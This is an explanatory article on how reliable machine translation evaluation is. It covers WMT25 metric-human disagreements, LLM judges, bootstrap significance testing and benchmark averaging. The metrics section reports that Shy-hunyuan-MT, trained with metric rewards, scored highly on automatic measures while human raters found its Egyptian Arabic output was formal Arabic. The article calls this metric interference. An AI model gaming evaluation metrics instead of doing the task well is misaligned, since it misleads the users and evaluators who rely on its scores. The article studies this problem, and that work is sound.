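Human annotators gave GPT-4.1's Egyptian Arabic 77.0 points and Shy-hunyuan-MT's 3.2, mainly because the smaller system seems to have written formal Arabic. Both LLM judges also scored GPT-4.1 higher, but only by 2 points (Command A) and 9 points (GPT-4.1), compared with 74 for the human annotators. The three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher and outweighed the judges. Scores from different learned metrics tend to be correlated, as Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge, so three of them provide less evidence than three independent measures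 would.

Other systems' ranks also changed substantially. The ranks below are calculated from the results Kocmi and colleagues published and include only the machine systems that people judged.

| Target language | System | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 16 (tied) |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 |
| Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 |
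| Italian | Laniqo | 10 | 18 |
| Bhojpuri | ONLINE-B | 4 | 14 |

The agreement between AutoRank and the human ranking depended on the language. Across the 18 machine systems that people judged in each language, the rank correlation between AutoRank and the human scores was 0.95 in Icelandic, 0.68 in Chinese and −0.27 in Egyptian Arabic. Choosing a system by its AutoRank would have worked well in Icelandic but worse than choosing at random in Egyptian Arabic.

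The Bhojpuri results show the limits of chrF++. IRB-MT and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 28.9 and 28.8, but human raters gave them 59.6 and 1.7, respectively. Shy-hunyuan-MT may have produced something close to Hindi, which shares a script and many words with Bhojpuri, although the scores alone can't confirm that.

GPT-4.1 and Command A judged their own translations alongside those of other systems, but their scores for two languages show no consistent sign that they favoured their own. In Czech, GPT-4.1 ranked its own translations second, and Command A ranked them first. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A ranked its own translations eighth, while GPT-4.1 ranked them joint third. Judges can still be unreliable without this bias. Both models ranked GPT-4.1 in the top two for Czech, where people ranked it sixth among the machine systems.

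A judge's proficiency in a language also affects its scores. Command A's developers did not optimise it for Icelandic, Estonian or Serbian, and it scored the human translations in all three lower than GPT-4.1 did, by about 12 points in Estonian and 8 in Serbian. This doesn't explain the result for Japanese, which Command A supports, because it still scored the human translation 9 points lower.

### Metrics as training targets

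Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair that people judged except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had used xCOMET and a GEMBA prompt as rewards in training, so it was trained to score well on metrics closely related to three of the five used in the ranking. Wenyiil, In2x and Laniqo, which all ranked much lower in the human evaluation than in the automatic one, had each used automatic scoring to choose among several candidate translations. Researchers call this problem metric interference. The automatic score alone doesn't show whether a system gained points by translating better or by exploiting a metric's mistakes.

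Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured the effect by comparing metrics with human scores for 14 language pairs. They did this first for all the systems, then only for those very unlikely to have used a metric in this way, which were mostly general-purpose models and online services.

Their main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares systems in pairs and scores a metric higher the more closely its statistical confidence in a difference matches that of the human scores. The table also gives a simpler measure, the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as people did. The last two rows are controls, which lack information that any proper metric would need.

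| Metric | Pairs in the human order, % | Soft accuracy, all systems | Soft accuracy, selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 84.9 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 83.9 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| chrF | 78.3 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 76.7 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 70.5 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET22 | 70.1 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi22 | 51.5 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| control with the translation only | 57.3 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
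| control with the source only | 47.6 | 0.509 | 0.495 |

COMET22 and MetricX-25 did better on the selected systems than on the full set, while the overlap metrics and the two judges hardly changed. If the smaller group were simply easier to rank, those would have improved too, so interference is the most likely reason for the learned metrics' poor results on the full set. It does not explain all of those results, because COMET22 did slightly worse than chrF, which compares only characters, even on the selected systems.

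This was surprising because learned metrics had beaten overlap metrics in recent years. Lavie and colleagues point out that the texts were harder and longer than before and the languages more varied. Averages also hide large differences between languages. MetricX-25 had a soft accuracy of 0.86 in Icelandic but 0.36 in Egyptian Arabic, while chrF stayed at about 0.85 or above in both. The result is a good reason to report an overlap metric alongside a learned one, rather than go back to overlap metrics alone.

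LLM judges were best at ranking systems but much worse at scoring single passages, where chrF and two metrics that compare word meanings with the reference took the top three places. A judge that can pick the better of two models may still be unsuitable for deciding which paragraphs a translator should check.

Metrics can also disagree about the same translation. For each passage at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to sort the systems' translations into ten equal groups. For 24% of translations, the highest and lowest placements were at least six groups apart.

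### Language variety, script and known biases

Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, meaning those a human annotator scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if a method catches most of the failures and raises few false alarms. In Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator scored 98% and the best metrics 84%. Many metrics scored 76%, the same as a control given only the source text, so they were probably no better than flagging every translation. In Serbian, the second annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and CometKiwi22 55%.

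Metrics can penalise a translation in the wrong script too much or too little. The Serbian word for "book" is *књига* in Cyrillic and *knjiga* in Latin script. The two spellings share no characters, since even the letter *a* has a different computer code in each script. An overlap metric with a Cyrillic reference would therefore give a perfect translation in Latin script a score near zero. Other metrics may barely penalise it. UvA-MT wrote 95.7% of its words in Latin script although the task required Cyrillic, and AutoRank still ranked it fifth among the systems that people judged. Human annotators ranked it twelfth, which may be too low because some of them penalised the alphabet heavily.

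Programs that check whether a translation is in the wrong language can have the same weakness. The one used at WMT25 often misidentified Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same text correctly after conversion to Cyrillic. Its warnings about Marathi were justified, because some systems had written partly or mostly in Hindi, which uses the same script.

CometKiwi has no information about the intended language, so in theory a model could score well by copying the English source. When Kocmi and colleagues tested this, a reference translation scored 0.55 on average, the untranslated source 0.23, and a text that was half source and half reference 0.38. Deleting the untranslated half raised the score slightly, to 0.41. Copying the source therefore did not raise scores, although fluent text in a third language might.

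Lavie and colleagues also summarise sets of difficult cases that research teams built to test the metrics. One set contained translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent but irrelevant text. Metrics that don't use a reference often scored these highly. Another set paired translations that differed only in the grammatical gender of a worker, where the source didn't specify the gender. Every metric in the analysis treated the two versions differently, by less than 4% for some and more than 70% for others. Most favoured the masculine version overall, but often favoured the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

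Metrics agree less well with human ratings for low-resource languages. In a set of 12,768 human ratings covering 11 language pairs involving African languages, the rank correlation between a metric's scores and the human ratings was below 0.4 within most pairs. For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, it was about 0.1. MetricX-25, which uses a 12-billion-parameter model, did about as well as chrF. Correlations on single translations understate how well a metric can rank whole systems, because random errors partly cancel out over many sentences. But if a metric consistently gives higher scores to the wrong variety of a language, the error remains, and testing on more sentences makes the wrong result look more certain.

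WMT (2026) included Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi in its next test of metrics, and put a Northern Sámi pair among the eight that teams should do first if they could not cover all 21. It also added a yes-or-no task in which a program decides whether a passage is free of errors. That answer is closer to what a publisher needs to know than a score out of 100, and the task is harder to pass with a metric that only ranks well on average.

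### Sampling error and the paired bootstrap

Suppose two models translate the same 1,000 sentences and Model A's average score is half a point higher. Model B might have scored higher on another 1,000 sentences of the same kind. The paired bootstrap estimates how easily that could happen, and it requires no new translations.

1. Score both models' translations of the same *n* sentences.
2. Draw *n* sentences at random from the test, returning each one before the next draw. Some sentences will appear twice or more and others not at all.
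3. Calculate both models' scores on the drawn sentences and subtract one from the other. For BLEU, this means adding up the counts again, because a BLEU score is not an average of sentence scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the test has not established which model is better.

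The same draw has to apply to both models. Some sentences are hard for every model, and a draw with many of them lowers both scores together, so much of the variation disappears in the subtraction. If each model's average has a standard error of 1 point and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2\rho}$$

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.41 points when the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.63 when their correlation (ρ) is 0.8. A paper that reports only the two separate standard errors leaves out the paired result, which readers need to compare the models.

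Sentences from one document share a subject and a style, so they are not independent. When a test consists of documents, drawing whole documents is safer than drawing individual sentences. At WMT25 this would leave very little to draw from for some kinds of text. The English fiction, for example, came from a single story.

### How large a difference has to be

Lavie and colleagues estimated two thresholds for the difference in metric score between two systems. The first is the difference at which a bootstrap test on the metric's own scores has an 80% chance of being significant. The second is the difference at which there is an 80% chance that human scores would confirm the metric's ranking of the two systems. COMET22 and CometKiwi22 run from 0 to 1 here, and the other metrics from 0 to 100.

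| Metric | Significant on the metric | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Command A as judge | 0.85 | 2.8 |

The estimates from WMT's 2024 contest, for English to German alone, were similar. A difference had to be about 0.97 BLEU or 0.0043 COMET22 to give 80% confidence that it was significant. In both years, the BLEU threshold was well above the half point that researchers have often treated as a real improvement.

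For most of these metrics, the score difference at which people could tell two models apart was three or four times the difference at which the metric could. A lead of 1.5 BLEU would probably hold up on more sentences of the same kind, but there is a fair chance that readers would not notice it or would prefer the other model. A bootstrap on metric scores tests only whether the same model would score higher on another sample of such sentences. Shy-hunyuan-MT's large lead over GPT-4.1 on xCOMET in Egyptian Arabic would very likely pass this test.

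These thresholds help interpret some close results in earlier comparisons. TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters led the larger Gemma 3 by 83.5 to 83.1 on COMET22, or 0.004 on the scale used here. Averaging over 55 languages makes even a small lead fairly stable, but this one is less than a quarter of the difference that people would usually confirm. Professional translators mostly preferred the larger Gemma 3.

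Lavie and colleagues stress that the thresholds are rough guides and do not replace a statistical test on the actual data. The thresholds are based on pooled data from 14 language pairs and apply to a test set as long as WMT25's. A test set with four times as many sentences would roughly halve the first threshold but reduce the second much less, because the second also depends on how well the metric matches human judgement.

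### A near-tie between Gemma and Qwen

The round-trip benchmark LiT has a close result near the top of its ranking. Skorobogat and colleagues sent 200 English texts through eight chains of languages and counted how many came back in acceptable form. They published averages for each kind of text and for each chain.

| Average | Qwen3.5-397B Thinking | Gemma-4-31B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| over eight categories of text | 73.8 | 73.0 |
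| over eight chains | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| over six chains, without the two low-resource ones | 85.8 | 85.2 |

Qwen leads in the first and third rows and Gemma in the second. The first two rows use the same translations and the same judge, and differ only in the weights. Informal texts make up a fifth of the benchmark, so they count for a fifth of the average over chains, but only an eighth of the average over categories. Gemma scored 56.9 on these texts and Qwen 45.0, and their extra weight in the average over chains is enough to put Gemma ahead.

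Skorobogat and colleagues resampled texts to estimate a standard error of 1.0 for each model's average over categories. If the two errors were unrelated, the standard error of Qwen's 0.8-point lead would be 1.41 points, and Qwen would come first in only about 71% of resamples. A paired test would be more sensitive, but the errors would need a correlation above 0.9 for the lead to be significant. The two models are best described as tied, even though a table sorted by average score lists one above the other.

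The models differ widely on particular chains, however. Gemma led by 90.0 to 77.0 on the South Asian chain, and Qwen led by 87.0 to 61.5 on the northern European one. With 200 texts per chain, the standard errors of these differences are about 4 points even without pairing, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The results by chain are therefore far more useful than the average to anyone choosing a model for a particular region.

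### Variation that resampling sentences leaves out

The standard error of 1.0 measures only how much the average would change with other texts of the same kinds if everything else, including the chains, stayed the same. Gemma's lead over Qwen ranged from 19 points on the African chain to −25.5 on the northern European one. Treating the eight chains as a sample of possible chains gives an average lead of 0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0. This standard error is at least three times the one from resampling texts, and it would stay about the same if the benchmark had 20,000 texts.

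The right standard error depends on the conclusion. Someone interested only in these chains can treat them as fixed and ignore the larger figure. But a conclusion about which model is better across languages in general rests on only eight observations, which Skorobogat and colleagues chose deliberately rather than at random. Claims about cross-lingual generalisation are of this broader kind because they concern languages outside the test.

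Prompts raise the same difficulty. Every resample contains answers to the one prompt that the tester used, so it cannot show what another wording would have done. In a simplified form, the variance of the measured difference between two models on a fixed set of languages is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}$$

where *S* is the number of sentences, *P* is the number of prompts, and the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the difference across sentences and across prompts. Suppose these are 20 points and 1.5 points. With 1,000 sentences and one prompt, the standard error is 1.6 points. Using 10,000 sentences reduces it only to 1.5, while keeping the 1,000 sentences and using four prompts reduces it to 1.0. An ordinary bootstrap of the first test would report 0.6, because it estimates only the sentence term.

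If random variation between runs affects each sentence separately, the spread of sentence scores in one run already includes it, so the bootstrap accounts for it. The bootstrap misses changes that affect a whole run at once, and only a second run can reveal them. For example, the provider might update the model, or a failure might make the script translate documents one paragraph at a time instead of whole.

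### A more reliable comparison

A better comparison of models need not be expensive. Translating the main WMT25 test set into all its languages cost about $32 with GPT-4.1, $7 with DeepSeek-V3 and $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used reasoning. At those prices, translating the set with four different prompts on all three models would cost less than $1,200.

1. Choose the languages, prompts, test sets and main metric before looking at any results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick, from several defensible averages, the one that favours a preferred model.
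2. Use three or more prompts for every model and at least two test sets, one of them recent. Repeat part of the test on another day.
3. Have a speaker of each language read a few outputs before scoring anything. Ten minutes would probably have been enough to notice formal Arabic where the task called for Egyptian.
4. Score the translations with metrics of different kinds, such as chrF++, one learned metric and one LLM judge from a company with no model in the comparison. Lavie and colleagues warn against judging a system with any metric that played a part in its training.
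5. Test the differences in pairs, drawing whole documents where possible, and publish the interval for each difference.
6. Give the results for each language and direction, and explain how any average weights them. With 55 languages and a 5% threshold, two equally good models would still differ "significantly" in about three languages by chance, so the threshold for a single language has to be stricter.
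7. Ask people to judge the cases that matter most, especially near-ties, low-resource languages and any language where the metrics disagree.

*Déjà Vu*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere and Google, argues that people who evaluate multilingual language models should adopt practices that machine translation researchers developed over decades, and it turns those practices into a checklist. The advice applies as much to tests of summaries or open-ended answers as to tests of translation, because those tests also rely on automatic judges and often use translated prompts.

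A small human check can be enough to find large failures. At WMT25, annotators took between 23 and 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language. At 90 seconds each, one person would need five hours to score 100 segments from each of two models. If single scores are as noisy as those Tencent measured, which had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the difference between the two models' averages would have a standard error of at least 2.2 points. Five hours of work could therefore easily expose a failure as large as Shy-hunyuan-MT's in Egyptian Arabic, but it could not separate two models that are a point apart. Price, speed or the results in one particular language would be a better basis for choosing between models that close.
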